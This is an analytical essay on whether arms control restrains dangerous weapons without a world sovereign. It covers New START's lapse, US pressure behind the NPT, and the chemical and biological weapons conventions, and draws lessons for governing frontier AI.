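### Possible only when unnecessary

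The strategist Colin Gray thought arms control was confused. In *House of Cards* (1992), he described an "arms control paradox," in which the countries most likely to fight each other are the least interested in limiting their weapons. In the words of the arms control scholar Bauer, Gray's view is that arms control is "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible." The United States, for example, has no arms treaty with Britain or France and does not want one.

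Gray reasoned that political rivalry drives the accumulation of weapons, so a treaty on weapons deals with a symptom. In a 1982 essay reprinted in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), he asked whether the Soviet political system would have to change before arms control could work. Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in 1987, after that system had begun to change. Krepon's history also fits the paradox, since he dates the high point of arms control to the decade from 1986 to 1996, when the Cold War was ending. Once relations were good, many people lost interest in treaties. Gallagher's *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes former advocates who decided in the 1990s that voluntary measures and joint projects would reduce the danger faster.

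The treaties of 1972 fit Gray's argument less well. Nixon signed them in Moscow while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Gray could answer that they banned only defenses that hardly worked and left the most important offensive competition open. That is largely true, but a ban on weapons that might work later still has some value to both sides.

Gray also overlooks what happens when relations worsen after governments sign a treaty. The United States and Russia agreed on New START during a brief thaw. They continued inspections for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and Russia still claimed to respect the limits while the United States was arming Ukraine in its war with Russia. Governments may need fairly good relations to sign a treaty, but the treaty can still restrain them after those relations worsen.

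Krepon thinks deterrence accounts for "no more than half" of the success in avoiding nuclear war, and that arms control deserves much of the rest. He doesn't explain how he arrived at that share, and any such estimate would be hard to justify. Wolfsthal, a former White House official, says more cautiously that the treaties arguably kept the arms race from getting worse. Deudney also regards arms control as real progress.

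On this view, the treaties may have been useful even though they collapsed. Krepon blames the collapse largely on choices by Putin, George W. Bush and Trump, who all wanted more freedom of action. But a sovereign is supposed to prevent such choices. None of the five treaties in the table lasted 32 years, which is a poor record if restraint must last for centuries.

### Since New START expired

New START ended on 5 February 2026, and the United States and Russia have not replaced it. Putin had offered to observe its numerical limits for another year, but accounts of the American response differ. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discuss a report that American and Russian envoys had made a handshake deal to stay within the limits for six months. Any such deal would have expired in August. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear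 Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that Trump turned the offer down.

Either way, the limits would have meant little, because there were no agreed definitions or inspections. Lewis expected American submarines to begin carrying more warheads and thought the Russians would have no way of knowing. Neither side has to tell the other how many warheads it has deployed, so the public cannot know whether either has exceeded the old limits.

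The United States wants a new agreement that includes China, which refuses, saying its arsenal is much smaller. *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) cites a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035, more than twice what it has now. In July China tested a missile over the Pacific, and in March President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal, according to Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. The United States is also planning "Golden Dome," a large expansion of its air and missile defenses. The ABM Treaty was meant to prevent this kind of expansion.

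In September the Kremlin's spokesman said arms control talks with Washington should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. They repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin acknowledged afterward that nobody would be forced to comply. Kimball was unimpressed because the three countries have held a formal nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

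If nuclear weapons remain unused long after the arms control treaties have ended, the treaties were not necessary to prevent their use. The period from 1949 to 1972 already offers some evidence of this, since the two superpowers had no agreed limits on the size of their arsenals and still got through the Cuban missile crisis without a nuclear attack. Even if the treaties were not necessary, they may have made an attack less likely.

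The years after February cannot settle whether the treaties reduced the risk of a nuclear attack. If the treaties had halved the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the chance of ten years without an attack would be about 95 percent with them still in force and 90 percent without them. Ten peaceful years would therefore be nearly as likely whether or not the treaties had mattered. An unbroken peace would have to last almost 220 years to be three times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one.

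Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that fear of catastrophe motivated Cold War negotiators, and that this fear is harder to create the longer several countries have nuclear weapons without using them.

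## Whether the nuclear order had a sovereign

No higher authority enforced the arms control treaties between the United States and Russia. But more than 180 other countries have no nuclear weapons, and when one has tried to get them, stronger governments have often threatened it, cut off its supplies or sent inspectors. If that pressure is why so few countries have the bomb, the nuclear record is only partly a case of independent states restraining one another.

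### Rules for countries without the bomb

The main rules come from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their weapons because each had exploded one before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire any. In exchange, these members can get help with peaceful nuclear energy, and the five nuclear members promise to pursue disarmament in good faith, but the treaty sets no deadline.

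In 1995 the members had to decide how long to extend the treaty. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), an essay critical of the organizations that promote nonproliferation, argues that countries without the bomb could have threatened to let it lapse unless the five began to disarm. Instead the members extended it forever, without a vote. According to H-Diplo/RJISSF's *Roundtable 15-35* (2024), the political scientist Nicholas Miller sees American coercion in the 1995 negotiations. His colleague Richard Betts later called the treaty "a simple demand to the nuclear weapons have-nots to remain so."

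Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian use. The five members that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons decide for themselves which civilian sites to open to inspection. If a country breaks its inspection agreement, the agency can report it to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize force. Any of the same five members can veto such a decision.

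Exporters also control what a would-be nuclear state can buy. After India tested a bomb in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on conditions for selling sensitive equipment. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, explains that they needed to act together because, without a cartel, more sellers enter the market and compete for customers. In her account, the United States and the Soviet Union kept that competition down.

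In 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, soon after investigators exposed a network that was selling Pakistani bomb technology. The resolution requires every UN member to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. It binds even countries that never joined the NPT, so it is probably the closest the nuclear order has come to world legislation. But the Council depends on each government to enforce it at home.

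### How Washington stopped its allies

Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has been a central aim of American policy since the start of the nuclear age, separate from containing the Soviet Union. The United States used treaties, alliances, sanctions and preventive force on "friend and foe alike." In his view, it did so to protect itself from nuclear attack and keep its freedom of action, since even a weak country with a few bombs is hard to threaten.

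Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor of the same model as the one that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007) uses declassified documents to describe the American response. In 1976 American officials learned that Taiwan was secretly seeking the technology to extract plutonium from used fuel, and demanded that it stop. The next year, after inspectors noticed suspicious work, they insisted that Taiwan redirect its nuclear research toward producing electricity, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave in. In 1978 they confronted Taiwan again over signs of secret uranium enrichment, and Chiang complained that Washington was treating his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate."

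The CIA also recruited agents inside Taiwan's nuclear research institute. In January 1988 the institute's deputy director vanished with his family while on vacation. American officials then visited and found a shielded laboratory that Taiwan had built despite its earlier promises. They made Taiwan dismantle it and shut down the reactor.

South Korea's nuclear weapons program began with doubts about American protection. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops, and President Park Chung-hee secretly set out to build a bomb. As Burr (2017) recounts in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, Park's government arranged to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. South Korean diplomats said the plant was for research and too small for weapons. An American official answered that in a year of continuous operation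 it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

Washington also worked through the suppliers. Canada agreed to sell South Korea a power reactor only if Seoul ratified the NPT, which it did in April 1975. A French official said his government would not object to losing the plutonium contract if the company received compensation. Park gave up the French deal in January 1976 and suspended the weapons program that December under "immense US pressure," according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*.

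West Germany's nuclear ambitions worried Moscow more than those of any other American ally. In the late 1950s the United States began sharing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, partly to keep them from building their own. By 1960 a congressional committee found that American control over some of these weapons had become dangerously weak. In the mid-1960s Washington gave up a plan for a jointly run NATO nuclear force and put more effort into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969, with American troops and nuclear weapons still on its soil.

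Hobbes would have recognized part of this arrangement, since he thought subjects owe obedience to whoever protects them. But an American president could withdraw the troops, and that prospect had driven Park to seek nuclear weapons.

In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti criticizes Gavin's account, arguing that the United States usually put the Cold War ahead of nonproliferation when the two conflicted. Julia Macdonald points out that Gavin counts so many policies as inhibition, from selling reactors to stationing weapons abroad, that it is hard to say what would not count. Both criticisms concern how consistently the United States pursued nonproliferation. They do little to weaken the evidence from Taiwan and South Korea, where the documents show that American officials made specific demands and both governments gave way.

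### Why the superpowers worked together

Some scholars describe the NPT as a bargain that most countries wanted, and others as a cartel that the superpowers imposed. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines these accounts in a mathematical model. In the model, most countries would rather go without nuclear weapons as long as their neighbors do too, but a few want the bomb regardless, and the superpowers have to stop them.

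Suppose that 40 countries could build a bomb and that the superpowers are willing to stop at most six. If only four insist on trying, the superpowers can stop them all, and the other 36 have no reason to change their minds. If ten insist, at least four will succeed. Some of their neighbors will then want bombs too, and the superpowers will have even more countries to stop. Coercion therefore works only if most countries comply willingly, which they do partly because they expect the superpowers to coerce the rest.

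Both superpowers also had to take part. If Washington had restrained its allies while Moscow armed its own, the United States would have been worse off. Coe and Vaynman think the two sides came together because of their experience with France and China, which both became much harder to manage around the time they got the bomb. Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fear of Germany and to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States, which made nuclear-armed allies more dangerous for Washington.

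On either explanation, two governments with no authority above them agreed to police everyone else. The hierarchy was itself a product of cooperation under anarchy, which weakens it as evidence that states cannot cooperate without a ruler.

Coe and Vaynman conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the arrangement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. They find support in data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the NPT or broke its rules.

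### Countries that got the bomb anyway

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. India often complained that the treaty kept countries without the bomb permanently subordinate. Burr writes that Washington could not change India's course, but had more influence over Taiwan, which depended on it for protection. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with countries that refuse full inspections.

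Pakistan benefited from the Cold War. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, said that the United States still objected to its nuclear program but would "set that aside for the time being." The political scientists Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller argue that Washington kept trying to restrain Israel, South Africa and Pakistan even after failing to stop them from building weapons, by pressing them to keep the weapons hidden and untested. This worked better with Israel than with Pakistan, which tested openly in 1998. Macdonald suspects that the United States would have pushed harder if these countries had been less useful to it. It could have refused to sell Israel F-4 jets until Israel joined the NPT.

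North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in January 2003. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions with Chinese and Russian support. That support has since collapsed. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* reports that China began calling for sanctions relief in 2018, and that Russia, which now buys North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine, opposes further pressure.

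All four countries had some protection from American pressure that Taiwan and South Korea lacked in the 1970s. Israel and Pakistan were useful to the United States, India was too big and independent to coerce, and North Korea had China's backing. A sovereign can also be lenient toward useful subjects, but they can't opt out of its laws the way states can withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice.

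### Three readings of the order

A sovereign needs a monopoly of force, authority that its subjects accept, and power over the strongest of them. The nuclear order never had a monopoly of force, since nine governments have nuclear weapons and the Security Council has no army of its own. It was widely accepted, since nearly every country has joined the NPT and most let foreign inspectors into their nuclear sites. But members can leave the treaty, so joining it is less than accepting a ruler. And nobody has been able to make the strongest states, the treaty's five nuclear-armed members, keep their promise to pursue disarmament.

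The order could be read as simply anarchy with rules, in which independent states made agreements because they found them useful, and powerful states put pressure on weaker ones, as they always have. This reading fits North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and India's refusal to join it. It fits Taiwan poorly, because American officials were deciding what Taiwanese scientists could study.

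Others see a few great powers ruling the rest. *The Nonproliferation Complex* argues that the great powers turned a project for nuclear peace into a means of keeping their superiority. Craig, who wants a world state, told E-International Relations that the nonproliferation system has become "an explicit arm of US foreign policy." In 1986 the political scientist Joseph Nye, a former American official, argued that the inequality could be morally acceptable under certain conditions, because total disarmament and a more equal distribution of weapons would both make nuclear war more likely. He and the critics agree that the hierarchy exists but disagree about whether it is justified.

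Iraq offers the best evidence for a third reading, partial world government. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear program, and international inspectors dismantled what they found. Countries with no special interest in Iraq accepted the Council's right to do this. But the Council could order this only because an American-led army had just defeated Iraq and none of the five permanent members used its veto. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Council's authorization, partly in the name of nonproliferation, and nobody could prevent or punish the invasion. The later attacks on Syrian and Iranian nuclear sites also went ahead without the Council's permission.

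Great-power rule seems to best describe how the order treated most countries without the bomb, though most of them complied willingly, as Coe and Vaynman argue. It does not describe relations among the great powers. In the 1970s a South Korean official could reasonably have felt that somebody was in charge of the world's nuclear weapons, but an American, Soviet or Chinese official had no reason to think so.

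### The review conference of 2026

Members of the NPT meet every five years to review it. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, and Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed. The conferences decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote four drafts. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last one omitted earlier criticism of the growth of nuclear arsenals and earlier references to no-first-use pledges and a successor to New START. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the five nuclear members, who resisted serious talk of disarmament. But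 the drafters also removed a passage about North Korea, so the softening did not favor only the five.

The final dispute was over Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked in February for the second time in eight months. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members "hostage." Iran's delegate complained that two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked one that had none. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to references to Iran's nuclear program that the United States insisted on including.

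Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime." That may prove too gloomy, because the treaty and its inspections remain in force whether or not a conference reaches agreement. Williams (2026), in *Disarmament by Replacement*, still counts the NPT among the intact pillars of the nuclear order. The failure does count against reading the order as a partial world government, because a government could have overruled Iran or the United States and the conference had no power to do so.

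### What hierarchy does to the argument

If the nuclear order was anarchy with rules, the premise that restraint worked without a sovereign holds. If the great powers ruled over other states, the premise holds for the peace between the superpowers but only partly for the fact that few states have nuclear weapons.

The number of nuclear states matters because more states make more pairs that could fight. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine nuclear states make 36 pairs, while 20 would make 190. If every pair had a 0.01 percent chance of nuclear war each year, nine states would have about a 75 percent chance of getting through 81 years without one, and 20 states would have about a 21 percent chance.

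The calculation is crude, since most pairs have no quarrel and there were fewer than nine nuclear states until 2006. Waltz, who welcomed a slow spread of nuclear weapons, would have rejected it entirely. Many countries may also have had their own reasons for not acquiring the bomb. Still, if American and Soviet pressure is a large part of why there are nine nuclear states rather than twenty, the absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence that independent states can manage such weapons without anyone in charge.

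The hierarchy in the nuclear order does not show that restraining catastrophic weapons requires a world state. The most dangerous rivalry, between the United States and the Soviet Union, had no authority above it and did not lead to nuclear war. The hierarchy fits better with Bostrom's suggestion that one sufficiently dominant superpower might provide the necessary control, but the United States was never that dominant. It needed Soviet help and could not stop India, Pakistan or North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons.

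Each nuclear arsenal had a sovereign at the national level, a state that ruled its own territory, paid its soldiers and could punish anyone who stole a warhead. The record is therefore no evidence of how nuclear weapons would fare among armed groups with no government. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, widespread fears for its nuclear material led the US Congress to pay to help secure it. Resolution 1540 likewise depends on every country having a government able to police its own people. Private companies build most frontier AI, so governments that wanted to copy the nuclear arrangement would have to control those companies before they could make credible promises to one another.

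The hierarchy may also be weakening. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter 2023) argues that the United States created much of the nonproliferation system and is losing the power to maintain it. On one common index, the United States had over 20 percent of the world's material power in the 1960s, when it persuaded West Germany not to acquire nuclear weapons, and 13 percent in 2016. It has supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while China and Russia have supplied 19. In 2014 it tried to make Vietnam forgo uranium enrichment as a condition of nuclear trade, but had to settle for a statement of intent because Japan and Russia would sell reactors on easier terms.

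South Korea has also become harder to dissuade from building nuclear weapons. In April 2023 the United States promised it closer consultation on nuclear matters and more visible deployments of American forces, and in return South Korea repeated the pledge it had made by ratifying the NPT in 1975. Anderson and colleagues see this as Washington having to "pay more" for the same restraint.

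## The biological and chemical weapons bans

The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, but the treaties on biological and chemical weapons make no such exception. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), opened for signature in 1972, forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins for use as weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), signed in 1993, does the same for poisonous chemicals and adds inspections. No world state enforces either treaty.

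### Poison gas before the 1993 convention

Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War and injured around a million. In 1925 governments agreed on the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Governments could still own such weapons, and many reserved the right to retaliate with them, so for those governments the protocol was a promise not to use them first.

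Italy broke that promise in Ethiopia in 1935. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937. Yet Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States did not use gas against one another's armies in the Second World War, although all four had stocks of it. Germany's stocks included thousands of tons of tabun, a nerve agent the Allies lacked. The German government had no general objection to using gas, since it murdered more than two million people with it, most of them Jews.

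Iraq had belonged to the Geneva Protocol since 1931, but it began using mustard gas against Iran in 1983 and later added nerve agents. United Nations investigators confirmed chemical attacks in 1984, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed perhaps 5,000 people.

Ethiopia, China, Iran and the Kurds had little or no ability to reply in kind, which suggests that fear of retaliation did much to prevent gas warfare in Europe. That fear does not explain every case of restraint. By 1945 Japan could hardly have retaliated against the United States, yet the United States never used gas in the Pacific, even though some American officers wanted to.

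### A taboo, a military habit or a poor weapon

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price traced the norm against gas to the 1899 Hague conference, where governments banned shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas. No army had a useful gas shell at the time, so governments gave up little by agreeing, and the ban marked gas as a separate and disreputable kind of weapon before anyone had a stake in it. Price did not think gas was simply useless. Soldiers had scorned other new weapons at first and then learned to use them well, but the stigma gave them less reason to learn with gas.

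Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. Britain and Germany had hoped to limit all three before the Second World War, and both had formally accepted clear rules for submarines. Only the restraint on gas lasted, so a clear rule was not enough. Legro attributes the difference to military culture. British air commanders believed in bombing and German submariners in sinking merchant ships, whereas neither army had built its way of fighting around gas. German generals wanted fast offensives, and contaminated ground would have slowed their own troops.

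The simplest explanation is that gas was a poor weapon for an army that had better ones. This is largely true, though it depends on the target. Wind can blow gas back, masks protect against much of it, and high explosive is more predictable. But Iraq found gas useful against Iranian infantry with little protection, and General Omar Bradley, who commanded American ground troops in Normandy, later wrote that even light use of persistent gas on Omaha Beach could have cost the Americans their foothold.

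These explanations are hard to separate because military culture includes beliefs about what works, and a stigma can shape those beliefs. Tannenwald's account of the nuclear taboo has the same problem. Winston Churchill did not treat gas as taboo. In 1940 his government prepared to use it on invading German troops, and in July 1944 he asked his military chiefs to study gassing German cities and told them to leave morality out of it. They advised against it, partly because Germany might retaliate. Their advice fits explanations based on deterrence and low military usefulness better than it fits Price's, though one British debate is not enough evidence to establish why Germany held back.

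### How chemical inspections work

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member declares its chemical weapons and destroys them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Inspectors also visit civilian factories that handle certain chemicals, to check that nobody is diverting them. A member that suspects another can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice, though none has ever done so. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop such an inspection, but the host may cover equipment and papers unrelated to the accusation.

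The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and had 193 members by December 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. By 2023 the members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, about 72,000 metric tons of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is good evidence that governments will accept intrusive inspections without a sovereign to impose them. Private companies accepted them too, and the main American chemical industry association supported the treaty. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that the inspections were acceptable partly because an inspector in a pesticide factory may learn a trade secret but will learn little that would help an enemy plan an attack.

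### Violations in Syria and Ukraine

No member is known to have used chemical weapons in the convention's first 15 years (Caves and Carus, 2022, *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order*). Syria was the first known violator. In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed roughly 1,400 people (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Syria then joined the convention under Russian and American pressure and to avoid air strikes, according to *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (Euronews, 2026). Its accession looks more like the great-power coercion of Taiwan and South Korea than an agreement among equals.

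Syria's declared stockpile was gone by 2014, but President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed Assad's forces for four attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*. Russia vetoed an extension of that investigation in 2017. The next year the OPCW's members, who can outvote Russia, told its staff to identify the attackers in Syria.

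Inspections showed early on that Syria had lied about its chemical weapons, but inspectors found the hidden weapons only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites with chemical weapons in 2013, the Associated Press (2026) reports. Inspectors suspected from 2014 that the list was incomplete, but they could not search the country freely. After Assad's fall they got much better access, and by March 2026 they thought that more than 100 places might have been involved, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). In May they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type that had hit Ghouta, UN Geneva (2026) reports.

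Even a cooperative government can lose track of suspected chemical weapons material. In January 2026 inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 suspicious cylinders and learned that they were no longer there. Syrian officials said the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard in December, although the OPCW had asked them to keep everything in place.

The evidence from Ukraine so far mostly concerns milder chemicals. The OPCW (2024) confirmed the tear gas CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench near the front, and it found CS again in two later reports. Police may use CS, but the convention forbids it as a method of warfare. In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, the German diplomat Korczynski (2026) said Russia had carried out over 12,500 attacks with tear gas and other toxic chemicals. He added that Dutch and German intelligence had established that Russia used chloropicrin, a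 choking agent. Both are accusations from governments that support Ukraine, and the OPCW did not name a culprit in any of its three reports.

The OPCW's staff are authorized to identify attackers in Syria, but would need a new decision from the members to do so elsewhere. Ukraine has therefore run its own investigation, which blamed Russian troops for a tear-gas attack in 2024. In November the OPCW found that Ukraine had handled the evidence properly (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Russia's envoy answered that the case rested on a fabricated Telegram post.

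The penalties have been light. Syria lost its vote in the OPCW in 2021 and got it back this July. Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session* reports that Russia has failed three times in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council. Neither penalty is much of a deterrent to a government at war. But nobody has shown that Russia used nerve agents on the battlefield. The ban may still be restraining the worst attacks, or Russian commanders may have found that tear gas is enough to drive soldiers out of a trench and into the open.

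### The Soviet biological program

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled that the president saw no need for them as a deterrent, because the United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

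The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons program. Around 1974 it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a maker of drugs and vaccines while developing anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole Soviet effort had employed about 60,000 people. He also wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and the convention provided for no inspections through which either government could have reassured the other.

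In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people downwind died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised the possibility of a violation in 1980, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and leading expert, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. After President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, Meselson's team mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

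Western governments therefore suspected the Soviet Union well before they knew what it was doing. They learned more from an accident and a defector than from the treaty. They discovered the scale of the program only after the defector, the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik, fled to Britain in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union had signed the treaty.

### Fifty years without verification

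Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating inspections in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheating while exposing commercial secrets and defensive research. Coe and Vaynman describe this tradeoff, in which inspections can reveal too little to detect cheating or too much for the inspected state's security.

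In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it. Like the NPT's review conferences, the group decides by consensus. On the last day of its August 2025 session, delegates were still discussing what "consensus" would mean for a proposed panel of science advisers, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). A year later the chairman again had to set aside the role of consensus so that other work could continue.

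By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They are further from inspections than that figure suggests. On verification, the draft would mainly create another group to discuss it, and the United States questioned whether anything that group considered should be legally binding. Members also disagree about controls on exports of biological materials and equipment, as NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains. Delegates have five working days left, from 7 to 11 December, before the Working Group reports to a review conference in 2027.

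CBW Events nevertheless credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. That is plausible, because a treaty can make a weapon disreputable and harder to buy even if determined cheating goes undetected. But a country that hid its program as well as the Soviet Union did would not appear in a count of countries with biological weapons.

### Giving up a weapon of little value

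Under Coe and Vaynman's condition for keeping a promise, how much monitoring a ban needs depends heavily on the value of the weapon. In the earlier example, cheating was worth 200, and monitors had to catch nearly all secret attempts to arm. If cheating is worth 30 or less and the other numbers stay the same, they don't need to catch any. Decades of compliance with a ban on a weapon worth 30 would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a ban on one worth 200 would hold.

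For the United States, the danger from a rival cheating on a ban was probably lower with chemical and biological weapons than with nuclear weapons. It gave up both while keeping its nuclear weapons, and it did not restart its biological program after the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, even though it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. In 1946 it had refused to risk such cheating on a nuclear weapons ban.

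A weapon with low military value can still be very destructive. In 1993 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax, spread over Washington on a calm, clear night, could kill between one and three million people. Governments have gone without a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, which supports the claim that such weapons can be restrained without a world state. But Soviet leaders evidently thought the same weapon was worth a huge secret program, and the reliability of a ban depends on the member that values the weapon most.

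### Civilian chemistry and biology

People who draw lessons for AI from these bans can fairly point out that chemistry and biology, like AI, have enormous civilian uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but Assad's forces in Syria also dropped it on towns. Farmers treat soil with chloropicrin, which was used as a weapon in the First World War. Among the nuclear treaties, only the NPT had to deal with a large civilian industry. The American and Soviet arms treaties covered missiles and bombers, which no company needs.

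The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention ban purposes instead of particular substances. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of poisoning with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists had once studied as a painkiller. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons replied that any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when somebody uses it to kill or harm people. Because the ban covers purposes, governments could accept it without giving up their chemical industries, and a ban on particular uses of AI might similarly let them keep their AI industries.

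Civilian industry also gave Biopreparat its cover. Inspectors have a better chance of finding chemical weapons because an army needs tons of gas and places to store it and load it into shells. A biologist can keep a deadly strain in one vial and grow more when a war is coming. AI resembles chemical weapons in that training a frontier system takes large data centers, but anyone with a copy of the finished system can make more, as with a biological agent.

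## The cost of forgoing nuclear weapons and of forgoing frontier AI

Governments gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because they had better ones. Nuclear weapons are far more useful than either, yet most countries that could build them have not. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, cited an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and scientists to build a bomb in a crash program, and nine countries have the bomb today. Whether states might show similar restraint with frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, depends partly on how much the countries that could have built the bomb gave up by not doing so, and whether they would give up more by forgoing AI.

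### Why most capable states have no bomb

Sagan compared three explanations of why states build nuclear weapons. In the security model, a state builds the bomb when it faces a serious military threat it cannot meet in any other way. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves the interests of particular groups at home. In the norms model, a state builds or refuses the bomb to show what kind of country it is. The same models explain why a state may forgo the bomb, either because it feels safe without one, because no powerful group at home would gain from one, or because it thinks respectable countries do not have one.

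The security model was the standard view when Sagan wrote. It explains how China's 1964 test pushed India toward the bomb, and how India's 1974 test pushed Pakistan. It also explains why many countries with a nuclear ally did not build their own weapons. The ally's promise to retaliate for them is a substitute, though an imperfect one, because the ally would risk its own cities by retaliating. Sagan thought each model explained some cases well and others badly.

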